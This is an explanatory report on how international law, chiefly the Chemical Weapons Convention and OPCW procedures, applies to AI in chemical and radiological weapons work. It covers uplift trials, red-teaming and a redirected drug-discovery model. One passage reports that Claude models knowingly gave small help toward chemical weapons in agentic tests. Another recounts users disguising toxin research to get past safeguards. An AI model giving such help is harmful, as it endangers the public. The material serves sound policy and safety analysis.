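# AI and chemical and radiological weapons: the missing international rules and who bears responsibility

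## What the missing rules are, and what rules already exist

The rules that bear on AI and chemical or radiological weapons come from bodies of law that developed separately. Arms control treaties prohibit states from making, keeping or using certain weapons. Export laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how abroad. Newer laws in the European Union and some US states put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No binding international agreement sets rules for how AI developers' systems may handle questions, data or laboratory tasks connected with chemical or radiological weapons.

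A job advertisement from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, brought the gap to wide notice in March 2026. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reports that it went up on LinkedIn about a week before 18 March. The advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, offers $245,000 to $285,000 a year and seeks a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five years in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and knowledge of "dirty bombs", which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. The person hired would test what Claude can do in this field, work out how someone might misuse it, review user traffic for violations and respond quickly to dangerous queries. Anthropic also welcomes experience with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency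 (IAEA), the two international bodies closest to the subject.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a similar vacancy, as Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported on 17 March, crediting the BBC. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, by the policy researcher Sofi (2026), overstates the likeness by calling the two roles near-identical. In *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI seeks a research engineer to build and maintain tests of dangerous capabilities across several fields, and does not ask for a background in weapons defence. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for work against misuse, one of them for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. A spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires such experts to stress-test its systems before a model is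 released.

In *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, Sim quotes the response to the March advertisement from Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*. Hare asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about chemicals and explosives, including dirty bombs. She then said, "There is no international treaty or other regulation for this type of work". Her claim also covered the use of AI with these weapons, and she added that all of it was happening out of sight. The Jerusalem Post later printed a version of the claim as fact, without attribution.

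Checking the claim takes some sorting, because "this type of work" covers several activities, and different rules apply to each.

### Four activities

The most familiar case is a chatbot answering a user's chemistry question. The developer has already decided, through training and filters, roughly where the model will help and where it will refuse. Most such questions are innocent, but a fact that helps a student can also help a poisoner. In a job advertisement for a model policy manager, OpenAI treats two questions as unsettled: how models should respond to requests involving chemical synthesis, and where legitimate inquiry ends and dangerous information begins.

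A company has to find out what a model knows before deciding what it should refuse, so the company handles weapons knowledge in-house. Most of the duties in Anthropic's job advertisement involve this work. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weak points, is also part of it. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role is for an expert in biological and chemical risks who would lead such tests. Governments sometimes take part. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a classifier, a program that flags suspect conversations, which Anthropic reports is already running on Claude traffic.

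Hare's question about safety applies to this in-house work. The Jerusalem Post reports a related warning that efforts to harden a model may expose it to more weapons data during training and evaluation. The worry is reasonable, but the advertisement only weakly supports it. Anthropic lists evaluation, monitoring and guardrails among the duties and nowhere proposes to teach Claude about weapons. Semafor's remark that the new employee will help train the model goes beyond the advertisement's text. Still, safety work is not fully separate from teaching a model about weapons, since a developer that trains a model to refuse needs examples of what to refuse. Testing also produces a concentrated store of sensitive material, such as threat models and graded test answers, that the company has to protect.

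Many specialised chemistry models take a molecular structure and return a prediction, such as the compound's likely toxicity, without holding a conversation. Sofi, drawing on an OPCW report of March 2026, writes that molecular modelling and AI-assisted synthesis planning let researchers identify chemical pathways faster and with less expertise than before. A policy on refusing dangerous questions is of little use for a program that outputs only a number or a structure. The developer may also be a university group or a drug company without a team like the one Anthropic is recruiting.

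The remaining activity is the use of AI to direct laboratory equipment. Software plans an experiment and sends the instructions to robots or other machines. The University of Sussex's *Calming the storm*, which describes fieldwork by Joshua Moon and Alexander Ghionis on AI and weapons prohibition, lists robotics and chemical manufacturing among the areas AI is changing. The OPCW (2026) assigned prediction, synthesis and production to one subgroup of its working group on AI, so that subgroup covers both the specialised models and the machines. The machines matter a good deal legally because, unlike chatbots and prediction tools, they make substances, an activity that arms control law already covers.

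The two job advertisements deal almost entirely with answering users and in-house testing, and Hare was presumably thinking of these. Chemistry models and automated synthesis also matter much less for radiological weapons, which depend on existing radioactive material rather than new molecules.

### What counts as a chemical or a radiological weapon

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one (a precursor), intended for a purpose that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) prohibits. Munitions and equipment made to release such chemicals also count as chemical weapons. The CWC has 193 States Parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It is the main treaty in the field, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it.

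The important word in the definition is "intended". Under the treaty, a chemical's purpose decides whether it is a weapon, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The criterion means that a new poison proposed by an AI model is banned as soon as someone intends to use it as a weapon, even if states have not added it to a list. The criterion is much less helpful to a developer trying to sort user requests, because two people can ask the same question about chlorine for opposite reasons and the developer sees only the question.

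A radiological weapon harms people by spreading radioactive material or exposing them to it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, but a radiological weapon does not need explosives. A nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and it requires special material that few states can produce. Radiological weapons are less destructive, but more people could plausibly build one, because the material could come from radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use routinely. States have written treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but none that bans radiological weapons outright.

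AI companies do not always keep the categories apart. In March, Anthropic included knowledge of dirty bombs in a job about explosives, and in July it advertised a single post covering both radiological and nuclear harms. The distinction matters in practice because the classifier Anthropic built with the US nuclear agency, which it describes as a safeguard against nuclear misuse, may not also catch a question about stolen medical radioactive sources.

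### Kinds of rule

Five kinds of rule could apply to an AI developer. They differ mainly in who makes them and who has to obey.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who must follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by agreement | The states that join | The CWC |
| Security Council resolution | The UN Security Council | All UN members, where the Council takes a binding decision | Resolution 1540 (2004), on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors |
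| Soft law | States, international bodies or industry groups | Nobody, as a legal duty | The IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources |
| National or regional law | Legislatures and regulators, including those of the EU | People and companies under their jurisdiction | US export regulations; the EU AI Act |
| Company policy | The company | Its staff and, through terms of use, its customers | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

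Treaties and Security Council resolutions have the most authority, and in this field they place duties on states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was an agreement between governments that, according to Time, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in international armed conflicts. The CWC also reaches private individuals, but indirectly. It requires each State Party to forbid people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. A person who makes a nerve agent in a garage therefore breaks a national law that the treaty required. Resolution 1540 works in much the same way.

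These rules reach an AI company only through national law. Its employees, like everyone else, are forbidden to make chemical weapons. But the company has to test its models for chemical knowledge, screen its users or report what it finds only if a legislature has required it to, and neither the CWC nor Resolution 1540 requires legislatures to do so.

Some jurisdictions have begun to act on their own. Sofi points to California's SB-53 and parts of the EU AI Act, which require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, and to New York's RAISE Act, which will add similar duties in 2027. Unlike any treaty in this field, these laws bind companies directly, though each covers only some companies.

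Soft law and company policy cover some of what binding rules do not. Both can be detailed and sensible, and a company may follow them for years, but nobody outside the company can require it to. Anthropic's policy once included a commitment to pause development if the company could not show adequate safety measures in time. Sofi recounts that Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, which it could do without anyone else's consent.

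### How far Hare's claim holds

If "international" in Hare's sentence covers both nouns, she means that there is no international treaty and no other international regulation. On this reading she is right, provided that her claim is about duties for AI developers. Weapons law binds states and, through national law, persons, but no binding international instrument on chemical and radiological weapons sets duties for AI developers. The OPCW, for example, has inspectors, laboratories and a treaty behind it, but as Sofi observes, it cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review or coordinate with the OPCW before releasing a new version.

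The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. It too addresses states, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no specific duty about chemical or radiological weapons.

If "international" applies only to the treaty, Hare is claiming that no regulation of any sort covers this work, which is too broad. The Californian and European laws are enough to refute that claim, and OpenAI's own job advertisement is a small piece of further evidence. OpenAI restricts the job to "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum) because the work may involve technology or technical data under US export controls. The cautious wording ("may require access") does not prove that any given test falls under those controls, but it does show that OpenAI already lets federal rules determine whom it can hire for the kind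 of in-house work Hare was asking about. Sofi makes a similar mistake in writing that companies are building their safeguards "in the absence of any external requirement", since the same article later lists several.

The Jerusalem Post reports that no treaty "or comparable global framework" governs the use of AI in connection with chemical, radiological or related weapons. This wording is more careful about the kind of rule that is missing, but it covers too many weapons. The claim is wrong for chemical weapons. A government that used AI to develop a nerve agent would violate the CWC, because the ban applies whatever tools are used. The claim is closer to the truth for radiological weapons, which have no comparable ban.

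Hare's remark that the work happens out of sight is largely fair. Outsiders can read the job advertisements and the published risk frameworks, but they see far less of the results. Sofi notes that the laboratories publish evaluations of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but do not typically detail whether the same models could assist a chemical attack.

The international rules on chemical and radiological weapons do not specify how careful a company must be if it has no wish to make a weapon but runs an AI system that might help someone who does. The general-purpose criterion depends on intention, so it deals adequately with a person who wants to poison others, but not with a developer that supplies general chemical knowledge to millions of customers and has no such intention.

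## What is known about the risk AI adds

How careful such a developer should be depends on how much uplift its system gives a would-be attacker. Uplift is researchers' term for the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the other sources available to them, such as textbooks and a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a passage from a library book may look alarming but provide no uplift.

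### Information, materials and skill

Making a chemical or radiological weapon takes both knowledge and physical resources. A person has to choose an agent, learn how others have made or obtained it, plan the work, and diagnose the problem when something fails. They also need precursors or a radioactive source, suitable equipment, a place to work, a way to handle the material safely, and a means of release.

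AI mainly affects the steps that depend on information. A language model can explain what a radioactive source is but cannot supply one. It can help with the physical steps only by giving advice, which someone still has to carry out.

Much of a chemist's practical skill is tacit knowledge, which comes from long practice and is hard to write down. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the organisation's expert working group, lists tacit knowledge among the barriers that have historically held back the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals, along with access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains.

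Past plots give some idea of how much can go wrong after the planning stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uses a database of incidents as a benchmark. Of the 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214 led to the use of one, and only 11 caused a hundred or more casualties. Of the 42 radiological plots, three led to a release and none caused a hundred casualties.

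### A drug-discovery model turned to toxicity

The best-known demonstration of the danger came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina that had never thought about weapons. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the firm to speak at a conference about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the resulting experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

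The firm already had a program that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. It normally penalized molecules that a second model predicted would be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent. In less than six hours on the firm's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, although the training data contained none of these. Many of the remaining molecules were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than publicly known agents.

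Nobody made any of these molecules, and the researchers did not test whether they were toxic or check whether a chemist could produce them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, not that the particular structures were poisonous. The toxicity scores may also be unreliable, because the model that produced them was trained mostly on pesticides, pollutants and drugs. The new molecules were quite unlike those, and predictions of this sort tend to be least reliable for molecules that don't resemble the training data.

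A few months later, four Swiss arms control specialists accepted that the experiment was a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). But they pointed out, following a published reply by the critic M. M. Blum, that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents and have published part of that knowledge. Anyone who wants a chemical weapon would find it easier to use an old method than to develop a new molecule. A new agent would be most useful to someone who hopes to evade control lists or detection equipment, which suggests a government programme more than a lone poisoner. Invernizzi co-wrote both this article and the original study, so the two are less opposed than they may look.

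The experiment also raised the question of how much researchers should publish about such work. Ekins writes in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The researchers had already left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. The White House, the FBI and the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, later took an interest. Ekins himself asks whether the work should have been published at all.

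### Planning tools and automated laboratories

Urbina and colleagues produced only computer designs. The OPCW's working group examined the steps between designing a substance and making it. The group had 15 members, worked through 2025, and relied on 26 presentations and published reviews.

The first technology the OPCW group examined is synthesis planning. A chemist gives the software a target molecule, and the software works backwards to simpler ingredients and proposes a series of reactions, using patterns learned from large databases of past experiments. These tools make planning faster and less dependent on expertise, and some are easy to obtain. The group found that some suppliers offer them online with little or no check on who is using them. Others publish the code, so anyone can install it on their own computer, where no supplier can watch for suspicious requests.

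Customers of a cloud laboratory design an experiment and submit it through a website, and the provider's robots carry it out remotely. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings, but the group expects them to spread as manufacturers sell standard, modular equipment.

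The group concludes that automation reduces the need for hands-on skill, because the machine does the work and the software makes many of the adjustments an experienced chemist would otherwise make. The group also concludes that automation makes a weapons effort harder to detect. Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer may not need to buy either. The group therefore wants the OPCW to monitor the field.

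The group words these findings cautiously. It writes that digital tools and remote laboratories could "in principle" take a user from design to finished molecule without handling the chemicals. It does not estimate how many people could do so now, or how often a provider would fail to notice. It also mentions some offsetting advantages. For example, automated laboratories can keep detailed digital records of what each customer ordered, which a private workshop does not. One policy review that the group cites judges the security problems of self-driving laboratories manageable if operators act early, keep humans accountable and protect their systems against intrusion.

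### Trials of what AI adds

To measure uplift, researchers need two groups of similar people, one with the AI system and one without. Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran one of the largest such trials, using an unnamed frontier model that had not yet been released.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and recruited 527, whom they assigned to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks. Those on the chemical task had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. The researchers chose this level because a complete beginner could not act on technical advice and an expert would not need it. Each participant then played the part of an attacker and wrote a plan. In the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, the aim was an attack with at least a hundred casualties.

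One group worked for a day with a search engine but no AI model. A second had the model from the start. A third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists then scored every plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which writers had used the model.

The researchers counted a model as providing "material uplift" only if it produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure. The gain also had to appear both when the model helped people write a plan from scratch and when it helped them improve an existing one.

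| Result | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's help at expert level | 69% | 19% | 68% |
| Material uplift over a search engine | No | No | Yes |
| Estimated chance that a plan leads to release of the agent | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| Benchmark for release, from past plots | 55% | 26% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Benchmark for mass casualties, from past plots | 3% | 4% | 2% |

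The chemical results show why a developer cannot judge uplift by reading its model's answers. Specialists rated more than two thirds of the model's chemical help as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, yet the plans made with the model were not materially better than those made with the search engine. The information may have been available online anyway, or the participants may have been unable to use it, but the results don't show which. In chemistry, the model came closest to the threshold when it helped people revise the operational, non-scientific parts of a plan.

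The radiological result is the only positive one, and Gupta and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the paper as only "slightly above" the threshold. Participants who revised their plans had four more hours as well as the model, and no group had the extra hours without the model, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. Extra time does not explain the whole result, because the clearest radiological gains were in the technical quality of plans that people wrote from scratch.

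Radiological plans easily beat their benchmarks, but those benchmarks rest on little data. The one for release is based on three releases in 42 plots, and the one for mass casualties on a single incident with 50 casualties. A plan with a 23 per cent chance of release passes the radiological benchmark but would fall far short of the chemical one. The estimates of success cover only plans that people wrote with the model's help, so they do not by themselves show what the model added. The radiological task also had one stage fewer than the chemical task, so a plan had fewer places to fail.

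Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so a participant in the radiological task could score well by describing how to obtain a radioactive source without obtaining one. The trial also compared the chatbot with a search engine, not with other chatbots, so it does not show what an attacker would lose if one company withdrew its model and the others did not.

The researchers report that after the trial, the developer retrained the model and updated its content filter, and that in a repeat test the score no longer exceeded the threshold. They give no figures for the repeat. If the finding holds, a developer can remove at least some radiological uplift before release, which is more useful for a regulator to know than the original score.

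Almost no earlier research can be compared with the radiological result. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, all from 2023 or later. Nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, combined all four kinds of weapon and found no significant uplift. Chemical weapons have been studied little more than radiological ones, even though companies' safety policies usually group them with biological weapons.

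The best evidence on whether advice turns into practical ability comes from biology. Gupta and colleagues summarise two relevant trials. The first, *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), was a preregistered randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it gave a modest benefit on intermediate steps. In the second, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology tasks on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The results suggest that AI helps much more with thinking about laboratory work than with doing it, although the tasks and participants differed.

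Neither result applies directly to chemistry. Growing cells and making a toxic compound require different skills, and a mistake with a toxic compound may injure the person making it. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the trial, though good evidence of the help a novice could get then, is weaker evidence of the help available now.

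Developers test their own models and publish conclusions about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Outsiders have trouble comparing these conclusions because companies define a novice differently, use different scoring, and often rely on experts' judgment without a control group. In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and Gupta and colleagues note that no company report met it in full. A developer may well be right that its model falls below a threshold, but a government has no common scale for checking the claim.

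A model's willingness to help is also distinct from its ability to help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in February on the risk of sabotage by its models. In some tests where the model operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This is evidence of weak refusals, but it does not establish that the help would have made a difference to anyone.

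### What real users have attempted

Volunteers in trials are only pretending. The main source on real behaviour is what companies find on their own services, which includes little on chemical weapons and less on radiological ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories of harm include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but neither chemical nor radiological weapons has a category of its own.

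Anthropic classes research on toxins as biology. McPhillips, reporting for CNN, describes five biological case studies in which users got around regional blocks or disguised the purpose of their research. The subjects included bird flu and novel venoms and toxins, which Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes as non-transmissible. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. The treaty on biological weapons bans toxin weapons by name, and the CWC's definition of chemical weapons also covers them, so Anthropic's toxin cases concern the OPCW as well.

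McPhillips adds that Anthropic found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. Such activity does not confirm a plot, because innocent researchers can ask the same questions as poisoners. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable, and cautions that they are not typical misuse. The cases show that people with something to hide do use chatbots for toxin research, but not how common this is or whether any of these people came closer to a weapon. Companies also cannot see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can run privately because their parameters are published.

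### Whether materials and skill are still the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that better information matters little because most attackers never lacked it. Chemists already know about the older agents, and people who intend mass casualties have rarely caused them. The laboratory trial with 153 novices supports this view, since AI did not significantly improve their performance at the bench. Brackmann and colleagues offer 3D printing as a precedent. When it was new, arms control experts feared that it would let people make weapons equipment at home and so avoid export controls. By 2022 it had not developed as they feared.

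However, these barriers could fall. Much of the skill barrier is knowing what to do when a step goes wrong, and an AI model that answers follow-up questions may lower it more than a textbook can. Automated equipment would lower it further by doing the work. Even the materials barrier depends partly on information. The OPCW group proposes using planning software to find production routes that rely on unlisted precursors, so that the organisation learns of gaps in its controls before an attacker does. The proposal assumes that the software can find such routes, and an attacker could use similar software.

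Much of this disagreement is about timing. The sceptics have better evidence on what novices could do with the models of 2025, while their opponents are mostly describing where the technology is heading. For chemical weapons, skill looks like the weaker of the two barriers. If cloud laboratories spread, an attacker's own skill in chemistry will matter less, and providers' checks on customers and their orders will matter more. The OPCW group found that some suppliers of planning software do no such checks, which raises doubts about whether the laboratories will.

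The sceptics' case is stronger for radiological weapons, because an attacker still has to steal, buy or divert a radioactive source. The one trial that found radiological uplift measured the quality of written plans and did not test whether a better plan would help anyone obtain a source.

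## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW's response to AI

Most people who want a chemical weapon still lack the materials and equipment to make one, and these are also what inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) check. States negotiated the treaty mainly to eliminate stockpiles and weapons factories, and it took effect in 1997. Its prohibitions are broad enough to cover a weapon developed with AI, but its declarations and inspections apply only to chemicals and the sites that handle them, so they do not cover AI models.

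Five articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention matter most for AI. All five apply in the United States, China, Britain and France, which have joined the treaty and are home to many of the leading AI developers.

| Article | Chatbot answers | Chemistry models | Automated laboratories | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: prohibitions | Probably only where someone knowingly helps a weapons effort | Where someone uses one to develop a weapon | Where someone uses one to make a weapon | States | Other states, which can ask for clarification or an inspection |
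| II: definitions | An answer is not a weapon | Neither the model nor its output is a weapon | The product is a weapon if its purpose is prohibited | Nobody directly; it fixes the meaning of the other articles | Nobody directly |
| VI: permitted chemistry | No | No | Yes, but most are probably too small to declare | States, and companies through national law | National authorities and OPCW inspectors |
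| VII: national measures | As Article I | As Article I | As Article I | People and companies, through national criminal law | National police and courts |
| XV: amendment | States could add a rule | States could add a rule | States could add a rule | All States Parties, once an amendment takes effect | Whoever the amendment names |

### Helping "in any way"

Under Article I, each State Party undertakes never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids a State Party.

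Article I's ban on assistance sets no minimum amount of help. Money and equipment count as assistance, and nothing in the text excludes advice or software. A government that gave another country's weapons chemists access to its own AI model, knowing what they were working on, would break Article I even if it sent them no chemicals.

A commercial chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a stranger asks it an apparently ordinary question and uses the answer to make a poison. The developer does not violate Article I directly, because that article binds states. But the national laws that carry out the treaty must forbid private persons to assist too, and the same uncertainty about what counts as assistance applies to those laws. The treaty does not define the word or mention knowledge or intention.

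The ban on assisting "in any way" probably applies only to a helper who has some awareness of what the help is for. Read literally, the phrase would cover the chatbot's answer, but also a chemistry textbook and a delivery of glassware, which states can hardly have meant to outlaw. The neighbouring verbs, "encourage" and "induce", also suggest that the drafters had deliberate conduct in mind, since people rarely do either by accident.

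On that reading, most chatbot answers fall outside Article I, including some that turn out to be harmful. That changes if a company learns that a user is working on a weapon and continues to serve them. The treaty does not specify how much suspicion counts as knowledge, so it is unclear whether a company knows about a conversation that its filters flagged but no employee read.

The important word for chemistry models is "develop", which the treaty also leaves undefined. A military laboratory that used a generative model to search for new nerve agents would be developing chemical weapons in the ordinary sense, well before anyone made one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran a similar search in 2021, but it did not have the prohibited purpose, because the firm wanted to show a conference how someone might misuse its software. Automated laboratories raise less difficulty, because if one makes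 a nerve agent for an attack, someone has produced a chemical weapon, whoever or whatever was operating the equipment.

### A definition that ignores the method

Article II sets out the general-purpose criterion, under which a chemical's purpose decides whether it is a weapon. Even a chemical with a lawful use counts as a weapon if its type or quantity is inconsistent with that use. For example, a company that claims to hold a toxic chemical for research would have difficulty justifying a warehouse full of it.

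The test depends on a quantity that an investigator can measure, so it works for an automated laboratory as well as for a warehouse, but not for a chatbot's answer.

Article II also lists the purposes that the treaty permits, including industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous knowledge in order to block it has a good claim to be doing protective work. In any case, its testers usually work with text, without any toxic chemicals.

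A case from early 2026 shows how little the method of production matters under the Convention. In February, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine. The toxin comes from a South and Central American frog, but laboratories have made it since the 1990s, and it is not on any of the treaty's lists. Describing his reply in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, wrote that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin and however it was made.

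Arias was writing about frogs and chemists, but the same reasoning covers a substance that a model designed or a robot assembled.

Besides chemicals, the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. Neither a general-purpose language model nor a program that predicts toxicity for drug companies fits any of these descriptions. Possessing, selling or publishing such a model therefore does not count as possessing or transferring a chemical weapon, even if the model contains a great deal of information about chemical weapons.

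### What governments declare and inspectors count

Under Article VI, states keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and in return they open part of their chemical industry to inspection.

The treaty sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have little peaceful use and either have served as weapons or closely resemble those that have. It includes nerve agents and the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

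Every year governments declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals. They also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of many unlisted organic chemicals, because a factory of that size could switch to making more dangerous ones. OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of the declared sites and compare what they find with the declarations.

OPCW inspectors have nothing to check in a chatbot, because it holds no chemicals and the Convention's schedules don't cover information. The same is true of a chemistry model, even one that has proposed an unknown nerve agent, because a predicted structure is not a chemical. Some entries in Schedule 1 cover whole families of related compounds, so a molecule that nobody has yet made may already be on the list. But the duty to declare it begins only when a laboratory makes or acquires it.

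Automated laboratories come within Article VI in principle. The treaty defines production as the formation of a chemical through a reaction, which includes a reaction that software starts remotely. In practice, most of these laboratories fall below the treaty's thresholds, because cloud laboratories generally serve researchers, who need far less material than a factory produces. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are much stricter and allow production only for permitted purposes and in limited amounts. But even they exempt small-scale medical and research work from declaration, so an inspector would ordinarily have no reason to visit.

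Article VI requires each state to take the measures necessary to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes. This duty goes further than the inspections, covering any quantity of any toxic chemical, including those not listed in the schedules. A government could be failing in this duty if it knew its cloud laboratories would make anything for anyone and did nothing. However, the treaty lets each government choose its own measures, and inspectors do not assess whether they are adequate.

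Under Article VI, a plant that makes a common industrial ingredient may have to report its output and receive foreign inspectors, while a company whose AI model gives expert-level help with chemistry has nothing to report.

There are good reasons for the division. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and analyse a sample, and a second laboratory can check the result. A model's abilities are harder to measure because they vary with the questions it is asked, the software connected to it and its latest round of training. As long as materials and practical skill remain the main barriers to making weapons, counting chemicals is a sensible way to look for them. It becomes less reliable as automated laboratories do more of the work in small quantities at sites that governments never declare.

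The OPCW already has trouble inspecting the sites it covers. In March 2026 Chris Rampling, the representative of Britain, one of the organisation's larger donors, supported a return to 241 industry inspections a year (*Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). By November the OPCW's revised budget for 2027 included them, which the British government welcomed (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Inspecting cloud laboratories as well would require more money and more inspectors.

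### How the treaty reaches people and companies

Article VII is the source of each state's duty to bind private people and companies through its criminal law.

States must also apply their criminal law to their own nationals abroad, but this part of Article VII refers only to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. If a French engineer in Singapore knowingly helped a weapons programme, France would need a law that covered her. The treaty does not require France to extend that law to what a French company does in Singapore, although France may choose to.

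For all three technologies, then, whether Article VII applies depends on what a person does. It covers the user who asks a model for help with a weapon, the employee who knowingly provides that help, and the customer who orders a nerve agent from a robotic laboratory. A state can comply without requiring developers to test their models or laboratory owners to check their customers.

Police and prosecutors enforce these laws. Each state must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed and set up a national authority to deal with the organisation. The OPCW follows the general state of legislation but does not supervise individual cases. Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the duty to adopt national measures includes being able to investigate an alleged use of chemicals as weapons. In a case involving AI, such an investigation might depend on chat records or a cloud laboratory's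 order history, but the CWC does not oblige companies to keep either.

### What the OPCW can demand

The OPCW has three main parts. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, is the highest authority and meets each year. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the organisation between Conferences. The Technical Secretariat, led by the Director-General, employs the inspectors and other staff.

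The OPCW works through governments. Its inspectors can enter a private chemical plant because the plant's government has promised them access and has passed a law requiring the owner to cooperate. No government has made a similar promise under the CWC about AI companies' evaluations, so the Secretariat can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for test results but cannot compel the companies to share them.

The Secretariat's powers are limited even in cases much closer to its main work. Discussing allegations that combatants had used chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, OPCW Director-General Arias said that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations. Because it must wait for states to act on alleged chemical attacks, it is not in a position to audit a software company.

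Article IX gives states somewhat stronger tools. A state that doubts another's compliance may ask for clarification, and the other state must answer within ten days. In March, the five European governments used this procedure over Navalny's death, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). A state can also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another state where it suspects a violation. The Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters majority.

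The "any place" open to a challenge inspection could include a cloud laboratory or an AI company's offices. But these inspections are meant to clear up possible violations of the treaty, and offering a chatbot with weak safeguards is not clearly a violation by anyone. The inspected state can also restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and AI companies would surely press it to do so. States have been reluctant to use the procedure, and none requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

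### How states could change the treaty

Article XV gives states two ways to change the Convention's text. Adding a duty on AI developers, or on governments to supervise them, would normally require the harder of the two.

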